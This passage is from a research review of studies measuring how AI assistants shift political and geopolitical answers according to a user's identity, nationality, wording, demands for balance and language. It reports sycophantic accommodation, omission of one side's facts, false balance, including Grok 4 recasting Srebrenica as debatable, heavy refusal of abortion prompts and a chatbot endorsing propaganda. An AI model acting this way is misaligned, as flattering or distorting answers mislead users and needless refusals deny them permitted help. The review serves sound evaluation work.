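When the models had cues to both the user's group and the user's opinion, their answers shifted by an average of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. This was close to the larger of the shifts that each cue produced alone, rather than their sum. Sometimes the models followed the views of the user's group over the opinion the user had just expressed. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives argued for the left-leaning side, the answers of Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B both moved to the right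 by almost 7 points.

It may also be harder to notice when an assistant adjusts its answer to suit the user's identity. The judges checked whether each answer left out one side's facts or arguments. They found such omissions in 9% of answers when the prompt had no cue, 20% when it included an identity and 28% when it included an opinion.

The identity descriptions in this study included each group's political outlook, and the system prompt said that the model was providing an analysis for a user with this background. That comes close to asking for a tailored answer, so a passing mention of one's politics would probably have less effect. The opinion passage, by contrast, may have understated the effect of a user's views. It appeared under its own heading beside the news item, and a model could have taken it as another text to criticise, which might explain Kimi's reversal. The judges' scores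 also correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.63, in a check of 100 answers that involved both cues.

The main results combine diplomacy with the four domestic domains, and all the dilemmas use the American left-right scale, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would side with a user's country.

### Swapping the countries

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) studies international conflict directly. Its main experiment changes the countries in the question, not the person asking, but it provides the background for the paper's test of the user's nationality.

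One study used 61 invented scenarios of possible violations of international law, set in the future so that none would match a real event. In one, the armed forces of Armenia recruit about 3,500 children from Azerbaijani communities in 2028. The paired prompt swaps the two countries. The model has to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the aggressor or defend the target. An even-handed model should treat both versions alike, but Mistral Small 3.2 discussed genocide as a possible charge only when Azerbaijan was recruiting the children.

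Seven open models answered 5,600 such pairs. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two answers in each pair and scored their inconsistency from 0 to 3 on each of five aspects: wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility. The total score can range from 0 to 15.

Two long answers will always differ somewhat, so a raw score of 4 means little by itself. Half the country pairs in the study were in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or invented ones, such as Valdoria and Kestran. All seven models were less consistent about the countries in conflict or tension than about the controls, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points.

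As the other control, Abboud and colleagues took a sample of the scenarios, kept the countries the same, and reworded only the opening line, "Please consider the following scenario". This directly measures how much the answers vary when nothing of substance changes.

| Average inconsistency, from 0 to 15 | Opening line reworded | Countries swapped | Added by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in conflict or tension | 2.54 | 3.78 | 1.24 |
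| Uncontested and invented countries | 2.25 | 2.82 | 0.57 |

Conflict between countries has a real effect, but a far smaller one than the raw score suggests. About two thirds of the score for countries in conflict would have appeared without any swap. The swap added 1.24 points, but 0.57 of those would be expected for any two countries, which leaves about 0.7 for the conflict itself.

Some of the difference arises because a model disputes the premise for one country but not the other, which isn't favouritism in the usual sense. When the prompt had Yemen dropping a 2,000-pound bomb on Saudi civilians, the larger Qwen3.5 model objected that Yemen's forces lacked the capacity, but it raised no such objection when the roles were reversed. The correction is reasonable, although two users asking mirror-image questions would still get different analyses. The smaller Qwen3.5 model rejected the premise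 for only one of the two countries in 22% of pairs involving conflict or tension. When Abboud and colleagues told it to accept the stated facts, its score fell by about a point.

Both Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were also less consistent on conflict pairs that included China than on other pairs, by 1.6 and 2.4 points. For the other models, the difference was at most 0.55 points. This fits the developer-policy explanation, though Chinese training text could produce the same pattern.

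When an answer pair favoured one country, it usually favoured Ukraine over Russia, Israel over Iran, and South Korea over North Korea. The judge's own knowledge may have influenced these verdicts. Among pairs with a clear favourite, the share favouring Iran over Israel rose from 13% to 36% when the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge, and the share favouring Russia over Ukraine rose from 18% to 28%. Each share comes from only about 30 pairs, but the results suggest that the lean toward Ukraine is more robust than the lean toward Israel.

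### A law student from one side or the other

Abboud and colleagues tested the effect of nationality by adding one line to the prompt that described the user as "a law student", a law student from the aggressor country, or one from the target country. The judge compared the answers without seeing this line.

The researchers scored each pair of answers +1 if the difference between them favoured each user's own country, −1 if it went against the users' countries, and 0 if it had no clear direction. A model's average score is therefore the share of pairs that favoured the users' countries minus the share that went against them.

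| Model | Moved toward the user's country | Moved away | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 21% | 9% | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33% | 23% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 21% | 15% | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 20% | 14% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 26% | 21% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 20% | 0.03 |

All seven models' net shifts were toward the user, but only the largest Qwen model's was statistically significant. If nationality had no effect and the models were independent, all seven would shift in the same direction about 1 time in 64. The models are not fully independent, because they answered the same scenarios, but a small general tendency to shift toward the user still seems more likely than none.

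Compared with their answers to a law student of no stated nationality, both Qwen models were significantly gentler on the aggressor when the user came from the aggressor country, but no model was significantly harsher on the aggressor when the user came from the country under attack.

The added line changed the text of the answers considerably. The inconsistency between answers to the Russian and Ukrainian users averaged between 2.1 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. But comparisons with the law student of no stated nationality gave changes of similar size, and in the other test, rewording the opening line produced an inconsistency of 2.5 points on the conflict scenarios. Most of the differences between the Russian's and the Ukrainian's answers were no larger than those a trivial change to the prompt would produce.

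Nationality can also affect the quality of answers. Older models sometimes gave worse answers to foreign users, according to MIT News' *Study*. Claude 3 Opus was less accurate on general knowledge and science for users from Iran than for equally educated users from the United States. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also withheld answers on some topics, including nuclear power and historical events. Those models are long out of date and the test did not measure stance, but a similar effect today would leave some users knowing less about a war even if the assistant's position did not change.

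### Why party labels seem to do more

A party label reversed the majority of answers in one experiment, while nationality barely changed the balance of answers in another. The two figures are in different units, so their ratio is meaningless, but the contrast is too large for the units alone to explain. The experiments differ in at least four ways.

Törnberg and Schimmel's user asks for the model's view on policy, where the answer depends on values, while Abboud and colleagues ask for legal work on agreed facts. Recruiting child soldiers, for example, is a war crime whoever is asking. In half of Abboud and colleagues' tasks, the prompt also tells the model which country to defend, so the user's nationality has little room to change the model's stance.

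The studies also differ in answer format. When a model must pick one letter, a small nudge can switch its answer from one side to the other. In a long legal analysis, the same nudge might add a sentence or soften an adjective, and a pair counts as a shift only if the judge's scores pass a threshold. Törnberg and Schimmel also selected the questions on which the parties disagree most, which gives a party label the best chance of affecting the answer.

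The two experiments also used different sets of models, but this probably isn't the main reason their results differ. GPT-OSS-120B was tested in both the study by Fu and colleagues and the nationality test. Its answers followed the user's conservative identity even when this conflicted with the user's stated opinion, but its net shift toward the user's country was only 0.05. The same model can evidently be sensitive to American political identity and barely affected by nationality, at least in these settings.

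That leaves how much the cue reveals about the answer the user wants. "Conservative Republican" almost gives away the preferred answer to a partisan survey question. It is much harder to tell how "a law student from India" wants a model to analyse an imaginary clash with China, and a law student presumably wants the legal analysis to be correct. Other audits of user identity don't fill the gap on nationality. For example, the user biographies that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote vary ideology, race, gender, age and education, but not nationality.

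This last difference may not hold for real wars. A Ukrainian's view of who is responsible for the invasion is easier to guess than a Republican's view of many domestic policies. If models adjust their answers to fit whatever view they can infer, the user's nationality might affect answers to a direct question about the war far more than it affected answers about invented scenarios.

DeepSeek's answers on Catalan independence differed by eight points between users who had stated opposite views. In Chalkidis's tests, GPT-5.4 mini also gave different answers about Ukraine, Gaza and Iran to users who showed which side they were on. Assistants can therefore adapt their answers on international and territorial questions to the user's views. This is some indirect evidence that a user's nationality could matter too, but the users in both cases revealed an opinion and not just a nationality, and Fu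 and colleagues found that a model's response to a user's opinion is a poor guide to its response to their nationality.

A better experiment would use the same models and vary the cue and the task separately. Users who give a nationality, a party or an opinion would each ask for a legal analysis of an invented attack and a direct judgment on a real war. If nationality had a large effect only on the direct judgments, the small shifts in Poli-Bias would be due to its task. If nationality had little effect on either task, the small shifts would be due to the use of nationality as the cue.

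### Which explanations these experiments can test

Party labels pulled answers in opposite directions, as accommodation predicts. Stated opinions did the same in most systems that answered. Much of this movement counts as sycophantic drift, since the users supplied no new evidence. Some of it probably occurred because the systems were following what looked like an instruction, and none of these study designs fully rules that out. Timoneda's conversations come closest, because the users never ask for an answer in a particular direction.

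The steady-position view fits the results poorly on contested American questions and well on settled ones. The nationality test results fit both this view and weak accommodation. Researchers would need more scenarios per model to tell the two apart, because a true net shift of 0.05 is hard to detect with the 256 pairs each model answered.

Only Timoneda compared topics, companies and releases in a way that can test whether developer policy explains the differences. The same systems that agreed with users about pizza toppings refused to discuss their own view of abortion, different companies' systems refused different people, and Grok's pattern changed with a new version. These findings fit that explanation but do not show that anyone chose these patterns.

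None of these experiments varied what the assistant retrieved, so whether its answers follow its sources remains untested. In a product with search and memory, the assistant could include a user's nationality in its search query, just as it can carry over the slant of a question.

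## Does loaded wording change the answer?

A user's wording can reveal a side even if they don't mention a nationality, a party or an opinion. Someone who asks about "the Kiev regime" has probably been reading different news from someone who asks about "the Ukrainian government". In the largest test so far, loaded words like these shifted every model's answers, though part of the shift probably occurred because the words also changed the question.

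### Contested terms, slanted premises and biographies

POLI-SHIFT, a test by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, covers ten models (seven with open weights and three closed) and ten topics, including the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. It has separate versions for the United States, Britain and Australia. Some topics apply in only one or two of these countries, so there are 23 combinations of topic and country.

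The prompts signalled a side through contested terms, a premise that one side takes for granted, or a user biography. Each of the 2,700 biographies opened with a line such as "I am a Black man in my 40s" and stated the user's education and politics. An ordinary question from a national election survey followed.

In one pair of contested wordings, British military aid goes either to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime in response to Russia's special military operation".

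For terms and premises, the models either chose one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or wrote up to 50 words, which three LLM judges rated on a five-point scale. Each prompt ran five times. The table shows how many points the answers moved toward the side whose words or premises the prompt used. Its last column shows the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users.

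| Model | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, open text | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, open text | Liberal against conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 | too few answers |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Command A | 1.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.81 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.55 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.69 | 1.15 |
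| Falcon 3 10B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.69 | too few answers |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.28 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 1.82 | 1.12 |
| Mistral Large | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.21 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 1.02 | 1.48 |

Contested terms moved answers by 0.74 points on average and slanted premises by 1.14, where one point is the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". All 40 of these effects were positive and statistically significant, but two premise effects were no longer significant once the researchers accounted for similarities between questions on the same topic.

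Loaded wording sometimes reversed a model's position on an issue, in 16.9% of matched pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. These figures average the two formats. Reversals were much more common in multiple choice (24.0% for open-weight models and 7.3% for closed ones) than in open text (9.8% and 1.2%).

The low reversal rate for closed models comes from two of the three, Claude and Gemini, which reversed in at most 0.9% of multiple-choice pairs. GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9%, close to the open-weight average, so the results don't show that closed models in general resist loaded wording.

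The open-text rates also depend heavily on the judge. For the open-weight models, they ranged from 7.8% with one judge to 20.5% with another. Still, across all ten models, 7.2% of open-text pairs reversed toward the side whose words the prompt used, and only 0.3% reversed away from it. Chance is not a good explanation for this gap, because random variation should reverse answers about equally often in both directions.

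The effects of premises are harder to interpret because the test partly measures whether a model challenges a disputed assumption. One open-text prompt is "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" If a model answers without challenging the premise, the judges will probably score its explanation as opposed to immigration. This may be why premises had a larger effect in open text than in multiple choice for eight of the ten models.

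The multiple-choice statements for the two sides make separate claims, so a model can agree with both without contradicting itself. For example, immigrants could pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and still lower some people's wages. The open-weight models agreed on average with both sides' statements in about a fifth of the topic-country pairs, and these cases accounted for 38% of their measured gap.

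### Words against stated politics

Biographies shifted answers toward the user's stated politics in all eight models with enough data. Race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. The profiles included Arab and Jewish users, but the published effects of race on stance combine all topics, so we can't tell whether those users got different answers about Gaza.

Claude Haiku 5.5 is harder to compare because it at first refused 26% of prompts from conservative users and 16% of those from liberals. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared only the questions it answered for both groups, the gap was 0.58 points, almost the same as before. Its refusals were mostly on domestic issues. It refused 72% of the abortion prompts, but only 4.5% of those on Gaza and 2.5% of those on Ukraine.

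For several models, the choice of words mattered at least as much as stated politics. DeepSeek's multiple-choice answers shifted by 1.55 points depending on the wording, while its answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 1.15 points. GPT-6 Luna and Command A followed the same pattern. Qwen's answers shifted more with stated politics (1.48 points) than with wording (0.51). The two tests use different questions, so small differences between them mean little. But these differences are large enough to suggest that a model can respond strongly to one kind of cue and weakly to another, as Fu and colleagues found for identities and opinions.

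### Gaza and Ukraine

Contested terms had their largest effect on questions about Gaza, at 1.10 points across the ten models and both formats. Gun control came next at 1.01, then Ukraine at 0.86, while immigration was last at 0.28.

Loaded wording had a larger effect on answers about Gaza than on answers about Ukraine only in the multiple-choice format (1.38 versus 0.89). In open text, the effects were nearly the same (0.82 and 0.83). Each average also comes from only 15 pairs of terms, so the ranking depends on which words the researchers chose. The paper gives no example of a Gaza pair. If its Gaza terms make stronger accusations than its Ukraine terms, a larger effect would be unsurprising and would not mean that models have weaker positions on Gaza.

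The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit suggests that loaded words could also affect the answers of an assistant with web search, by changing which articles the search returns.

### When the words change the question

Before collecting data, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues registered a prediction that assumed the two versions of a question would mean the same thing. In the paper, they drop this assumption and describe their result as sensitivity to politically loaded wording, because contested terms can imply different claims about the world.

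In the Ukraine pair, for example, "unprovoked" is a claim about the cause of the war, and it rules out the view that NATO's expansion provoked it. "Special military operation" is Russia's official name for the invasion and suggests something limited. "Regime" suggests that the Ukrainian government is illegitimate. Both statements describe the aid as a response to these events, and the case for helping a legitimate government against an unprovoked invasion is stronger than the case for helping a regime against a limited operation. Somebody who took each description at face value could reasonably agree more with the first statement.

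A model that rejects Russia's description may firmly support the aid, but a five-point scale has no option for "yes to the aid, no to the wording". If the model picks "neither agree nor disagree", it will appear to have moved toward Russia, although its view of the aid hasn't changed.

One way to separate a changed question from a changed answer is to move the loaded words out of the question. The user could first write, "I've been reading about the Kiev regime and Russia's special military operation," or the equivalent with the Ukrainian side's words. Both users would then ask, "Should the UK give military aid to Ukraine?" Suppose the average scores, where 5 is full support for aid, came out like this:

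| Position of the loaded words | Ukrainian side's words | Russian side's words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the statement | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| In a sentence before a plain question | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.3 |

The gap of 0.3 can't come from a changed question, because the question is now identical. The user's vocabulary is also no evidence about whether Britain should send aid, so this part is unwarranted by the Bayesian standard. The other 0.7 appears only when the model has to accept the loaded words to agree with the statement, so the changed question is the more likely cause. This split is approximate, because loaded words may have less influence when they are further from the question, in which case some of the 0.7 is also unwarranted.

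A third version could attribute the words to a newspaper the user has been reading but does not endorse. If the gap of 0.3 remained, the words themselves would probably be causing it, through their associations in the training text. If the gap disappeared, it would more likely have come from the assistant accommodating the user.

POLI-SHIFT has no such versions, but comparing its two formats offers a hint. In open text, a model can support the aid and still object to the wording. If some of the multiple-choice gap arose because models could not object, the gap should be smaller in open text. It was smaller for nine of the ten models, and the average fell from 0.92 to 0.55 points. On Ukraine, however, it barely fell, from 0.89 to 0.83. The formats also differ in other ways that could explain the drop. The judges did not know which version of the prompt a model had received, but an answer that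 repeated "the Kiev regime" might still have looked more pro-Russian to them.

The same problem may explain why GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward Ukraine even when Chalkidis's template prompts favored Russia. Those prompts used the phrase "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine being justified", which combines Russia's position with the word "invasion", which its government rejects. Chalkidis argues that the answers followed what the phrase implied rather than the user's side. That is plausible, but the model may also have been rebutting the bare claim that the invasion was justified.

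### Positions that reworded questions did not move

Rewording a question does not change every position a model takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 mostly geopolitical issues and then reversed the wording. For example, they asked whether Russia was justified in starting its military campaign in 2022, and then whether it was unjustified. A model that tends to say yes would say yes to both and contradict itself.

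The reversed question changed a model's stance in 27 of 216 combinations of model and issue, while a short argument against the model's first answer changed it in 45. The figure of 27 may overstate the effect of reversed wording, because in about a fifth of the combinations at least one of three ordinary paraphrases had already produced the opposite stance.

Some of the reversed questions also differed in meaning from the originals. One pair asked whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, and many people would say yes to both.

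None of the methods that Alali and colleagues tried changed any model's answer on whether Palestinians are oppressed. Two small models, Mistral 7B and a Llama model, gave the opposite answer to at least one paraphrase of the question about which side was justified in the war in Ukraine, but the other methods changed only Mistral's overall stance. This stability is compatible with POLI-SHIFT's findings, because Alali and colleagues recorded only which side an answer supported, so a model that went from strong to lukewarm support for Ukraine would count as unchanged. They also asked who was in the right, while the POLI-SHIFT pair is about how Britain should respond to the war, and people who blame Russia have more room to disagree about that.

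### Demands for "both sides"

Some users push for a certain kind of answer rather than for a side. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested how AI assistants respond when a user demands balance on an atrocity for which courts or strong evidence have already established who was responsible.

Claude Opus 4 wrote 15 scenarios set in real conflicts, including those in Ukraine, Myanmar and eastern Congo. Kryshtal tested each scenario in its basic form and in five variations, so each of nine model configurations had 90 three-turn conversations. In the pressure variation, the user asked for something like a "neutral, balanced analysis" of a genocide, or insisted that the discussion was purely academic.

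In one conversation, the user was writing a summary about Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosniak men and boys in July 1995. International courts have ruled that this was genocide. The user said some Serbian partners found the word "genocide" prejudicial and asked for a version that treated the matter as an open question. Grok 4 agreed, retitled the text "The Srebrenica Events of July 1995" and introduced genocide later as one perspective among several.

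In the basic scenarios, most configurations failed 13 to 20% of the time. Under pressure, the main text gives a failure rate of 87 to 100% for the five most affected. The abstract's range of 80 to 100% is safer because DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode failed 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini went from 13% to 100%, and Grok 4 from 20% to 87%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended thinking stayed at 7%.

Each of these rates comes from only 15 conversations. The 87% rate represents 13 failures, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 96%. Even so, an increase from 3 failures to 13 is far too large to attribute to chance.

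### How the study scored failure

A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and Kryshtal counted 7 or above as a failure. An answer that only defaults to a "both sides" framing scores 5 or 6, so it does not fail. A score of 7 requires something worse, such as presenting genocide denial as a valid position in a debate. The failure rate may therefore understate how common false balance is, and a small rise in scores, from 6 to 7, could produce a large rise in failures.

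Claude Sonnet 4 judged the transcripts, but it was also one of the tested models and helped run the conversations. It may have favoured itself, though OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest overall failure rate, at 6%. Kryshtal reports an agreement of 0.81 between five runs of Claude on the same transcripts, which measures Claude's consistency rather than whether people would agree with it. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample without seeing Claude's scores, and Kryshtal used their assessments to calibrate the rules, but the paper gives no figure for how well they agreed with Claude.

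The scores are probably most reliable for cases like Srebrenica, where the right answer is clear. They are less reliable for current wars. Conversations about Israel and Palestine and about Russia and Ukraine had the worst average scores, while those about Rwanda and its neighbours had some of the best. Kryshtal suggests that models learn about old conflicts from scholars and tribunals, and about current ones from partisan news. More of the facts about current wars may also be unsettled, in which case some two-sided answers were reasonable and the judge was too strict.

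### Drift toward the middle

In the Srebrenica conversation, Grok went from treating the genocide as a fact to treating it as a matter of debate, which is like going from 99% to 50%. A request for balance is not evidence about what happened, so the change was unwarranted. Neither the user nor Grok claimed that the Bosnian Serb forces were innocent. The change is still accommodation, because the model adopted the view it attributed to the user, in this case that nobody can say who is right.

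Most of the tests described so far would miss this kind of drift. On a scale from −2 to +2, an answer that hedges on a settled fact scores closer to zero, so it looks less biased. Comparing users from opposite sides would miss it too, because if a Serbian and a Bosniak user both demanded balance and both got the Srebrenica answer, the difference between their scores would be zero.

False balance helps whichever side has something to deny. It can result from training that is sensible for other questions. A two-sided answer is appropriate on whether Britain should arm Ukraine, and Anthropic's test of even-handedness gives credit for equally helpful answers to both sides. Kryshtal argues that this standard does not fit cases where a tribunal has assigned responsibility. An assistant therefore has to decide whether a question is settled before deciding how much balance the answer needs.

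*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) scored false balance separately from taking the wrong side. The researchers collected 500 historical events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account and a distorted one that governments or political movements have promoted. Five models wrote about every event in 11 formats, such as museum labels and social media posts. Three judge models decided whether each text was closer to the factual account, and sorted the rest into four classes: endorsing the distortion, softening or omitting the worst facts, false balance, or mostly factual with minor flaws.

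With neutral prompts, 10.6 to 31.6% of texts failed the first step, depending on the model. Few of these endorsed the distortion outright (0.8 to 4.2%), so a test that counted only endorsements would have missed nearly all the failures. False balance was far more common, making up 28.5% of failures for GPT-4.1-mini and 44.7% for Grok 3 mini. Softening or omission accounted for more than half of GPT-4.1-mini's failures.

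The shares are rough because the judges assigned the same class only 59% of the time. The definition of false balance also includes neutrally presenting opposing views when the user asks for them, so a model could fail for writing arguments for both sides of a debate as the prompt requested.

When the prompts asked for the distorted version, 80.7% to 96.9% of texts failed. These figures resemble Kryshtal's, but the requests were different. A user who asks for a post defending a country against "false accusations" is asking for a one-sided text, and a model that writes it is following an instruction. The same is partly true of the Srebrenica conversation, since Grok was editing a document at the user's request. Neither study included a follow-up question asking the model what had happened.

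A follow-up question would show whether a request for balance changes a model's stance or only the text it writes. A user could request a "balanced" summary of Srebrenica and then ask, in the same conversation, whether it was genocide. A model that answered yes would have written a misleading summary without changing its stance. Making the same request about an open question, such as military aid, would show whether the model distinguishes settled questions from open ones or presents both sides whenever a user asks for them.

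## Does the language of the question change the answer?

When researchers asked assistants the same questions in several languages, the answers differed greatly on some topics and very little on others.

### Deaths in the same airstrike

Early evidence came from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked it how many people had died in particular airstrikes, such as the Israeli strike on the Nuseirat refugee camp on 21 August 2014. They drew 50 Israeli strikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish strikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflict, and asked about each strike 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

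The model's death estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with standard errors of 11 and 12 points. These percentages are relative to the average of the two estimates, so if the model estimated ten deaths in Arabic, it would typically estimate about seven in Hebrew. The model was also much more likely to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when asked in the attacker's language. Counting those answers as zero deaths would widen the gap to more than 50%.

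The amount of training text in each language does not explain the difference well. The number was lower in the attacker's language both times, even though Hebrew has far fewer speakers than Arabic and Turkish has far more than Kurdish.

Steinert and Kazenwadel also checked the Arabic press, which gave about the same death tolls as the database. GPT-3.5 gave higher figures in both Arabic and Hebrew, so the lower Hebrew estimates were probably closer to the truth. They suggest that the model could not match a strike to its death toll and instead gave the number from a deadlier, better-known attack. Arabic text probably covers more such attacks on Palestinians. When asked in Turkish about Turkish airstrikes, the model often described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave, which resembles a 2021 killing of Turkish captives by Kurdish militants. The researchers found a Turkish news report with a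 death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. They had no access to a similar archive of Hebrew or Kurdish news, so they could not directly compare the two sides' coverage.

A smaller test of GPT-4 showed the same pattern, with fewer denials. Both models are obsolete, and an assistant with web search could now look up the death toll. The study also measured factual errors rather than stance. But the number of people who died doesn't depend on the language of the question, so the answers should not have differed.

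### One war in 112 languages

Chupilkin's study of the war in Ukraine, from September 2026, tested much newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its twenty statements form ten pairs. In one pair, the first statement assigns substantial responsibility for the war to NATO's expansion, and the second assigns it to Russia's expansionist foreign policy. For each language $l$, Chupilkin calculated a balance:

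$$B_l = \bar{y}_{l,\text{Russia}} - \bar{y}_{l,\text{Ukraine}}$$

Here $\bar{y}_{l,\text{Russia}}$ is the average agreement with the ten pro-Russian statements and $\bar{y}_{l,\text{Ukraine}}$ is the average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian ones. The balance can range from −100 to 100. For instance, average agreement of 15 with the pro-Russian statements and 85 with the pro-Ukrainian ones gives a balance of −70.

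The models' answers favoured Ukraine in every language, including Russian. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. It was closest to zero in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3. Somebody who switched from Ukrainian to Russian would usually get a weaker version of the same verdict.

Chupilkin then averaged the scores of each country's official languages and compared them with political data. Countries whose languages produced relatively Russia-leaning answers tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). At that correlation, the language scores account for about a third of the variation in opinion between countries. Countries with more Russia-leaning answers also tended to give Ukraine less support in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and less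 aid relative to their economies (−0.71 between balance and aid, across 41 donors).

Chupilkin proposes that wartime messages enter training text and then shape models' answers, and parts of this account are well supported. Li and colleagues found state media in training collections in 114 languages. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *State media control influences large language models*. They found that extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. They also found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. Models were more positive about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom, although they call this result correlational.

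The role of wartime messages is still conjecture, and ordinary local journalism could produce the same pattern without an information campaign. Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia and Poland had the most pro-Ukrainian scores after Ukraine itself, and people there had reasons to distrust Russia long before 2022. If a model tailored its answers to what a Latvian or Lao speaker probably wanted to hear, those answers would also resemble opinion polls. Chupilkin gave the models no national persona, but the language of a question is itself a clue to who is asking.

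Poor comprehension could also explain some results in small languages. If a model only half understands two opposing statements, it may give both a middling score. The balance then moves toward zero, which on this measure looks like a lean toward Russia. A bad translation could have the same effect, and Chupilkin relied on automatic translation and checking. Either problem might explain part of Sango's score, as it might Mistral's odd votes on Swiss referendums in Romansh. Both are much less likely to explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, because large models handle those languages well.

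### Why other studies disagree

Alali and colleagues asked seven models about seven disputes in the languages of both sides. In 18 of 49 cases (36.7%), the model's stance reversed when the language changed. On the Aegean islands, for example, GPT-4o mini supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. The researchers determined the stance in each language from only three answers, generated at a high temperature. On Kashmir, eight of the nine models in the wider study had already given conflicting answers to paraphrases in English. Translation was another weakness. In the Russian version of the Ukraine question printed in the paper, the word "justified" is missing, and the question is roughly which side "came out" in the conflict.

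None of the seven models changed sides between languages on who was justified in the war in Ukraine, which is consistent with Chupilkin's result.

Policy Genome, a project that audits AI systems for propaganda, ran a much smaller test in January 2026. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes asking six chatbots seven questions about Russian disinformation, such as whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed Kremlin terminology in two of its seven Russian answers (29%). With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

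The result for Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, is harder to attribute to chance. It endorsed Kremlin propaganda in six of its seven Russian answers (86%) and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* that Alice answered the English question about Bucha correctly, then replaced its answer with a refusal. The model could evidently produce the correct answer, so a filter on its output probably caused the refusal, which makes it a matter of developer policy. The four Western chatbots never endorsed propaganda outright, and the test gives little reason to think that language greatly affects their answers.

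Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that language made only a "marginal" difference. They gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, such as the Korean War, along with two countries' views of each event. Each model could choose either view, call both equally correct, or call both wrong. The researchers compared English prompts with machine translations into Russian, Chinese and French.

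Their tables show more variation than "marginal" suggests. On 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American view 11 times in English, eight in Chinese, six in Russian and 12 in French. On 25 events involving the United States and the Soviet Union, all four models chose the Soviet view more often in Russian than in English, and the American view less often. They chose the Soviet view 12 to 28% of the time in English and 16 to 36% in Russian. All four also moved toward the Soviet view on 29 events involving the Soviet Union and China.

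Chinese prompts had no such consistent effect. Alibaba's Qwen chose the American view over China's more often when prompted in Chinese (50%) than in English (29%). There were few events, and the tables do not show how much the answers varied when a question was repeated in the same language. The data therefore fit a modest effect for Russian and no clear effect for Chinese.

Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, got mixed results on East Asia. They tested GPT-4 and four small models built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese or English speakers. On factual questions about "your country", such as its dialling code, the models usually answered for the country whose language the user wrote in. Asked in Chinese, for example, Llama 3 gave China's answer 53% of the time and the American answer 16%.

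On four historical and territorial disputes, the model's origin mattered more than the language of the question. On the three disputes that involve Korea, the Korean model supported Korea no more often in Korean (seven of 12 answers) than in the other languages (seven to nine of 12 in each). The Chinese model assigned the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo to China in three of four answers in both Chinese and Korean, one of four in Japanese and none of four in English. These results suggest that models don't simply adopt the view common in the user's language. With only 16 dispute questions in each language, though, one or two odd answers can change the results.

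| Study | Task | Models | Scoring | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinert and Kazenwadel | Recall a death toll | GPT-3.5 | Number of deaths | Large |
| Chupilkin | Rate statements about the war in Ukraine | Three current commercial models | Degree of agreement | Moderate, with no change of side |
| Alali and colleagues | Take a side without documents | Seven, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek | Side only, by an LLM judge | 18 of 49 stances reversed |
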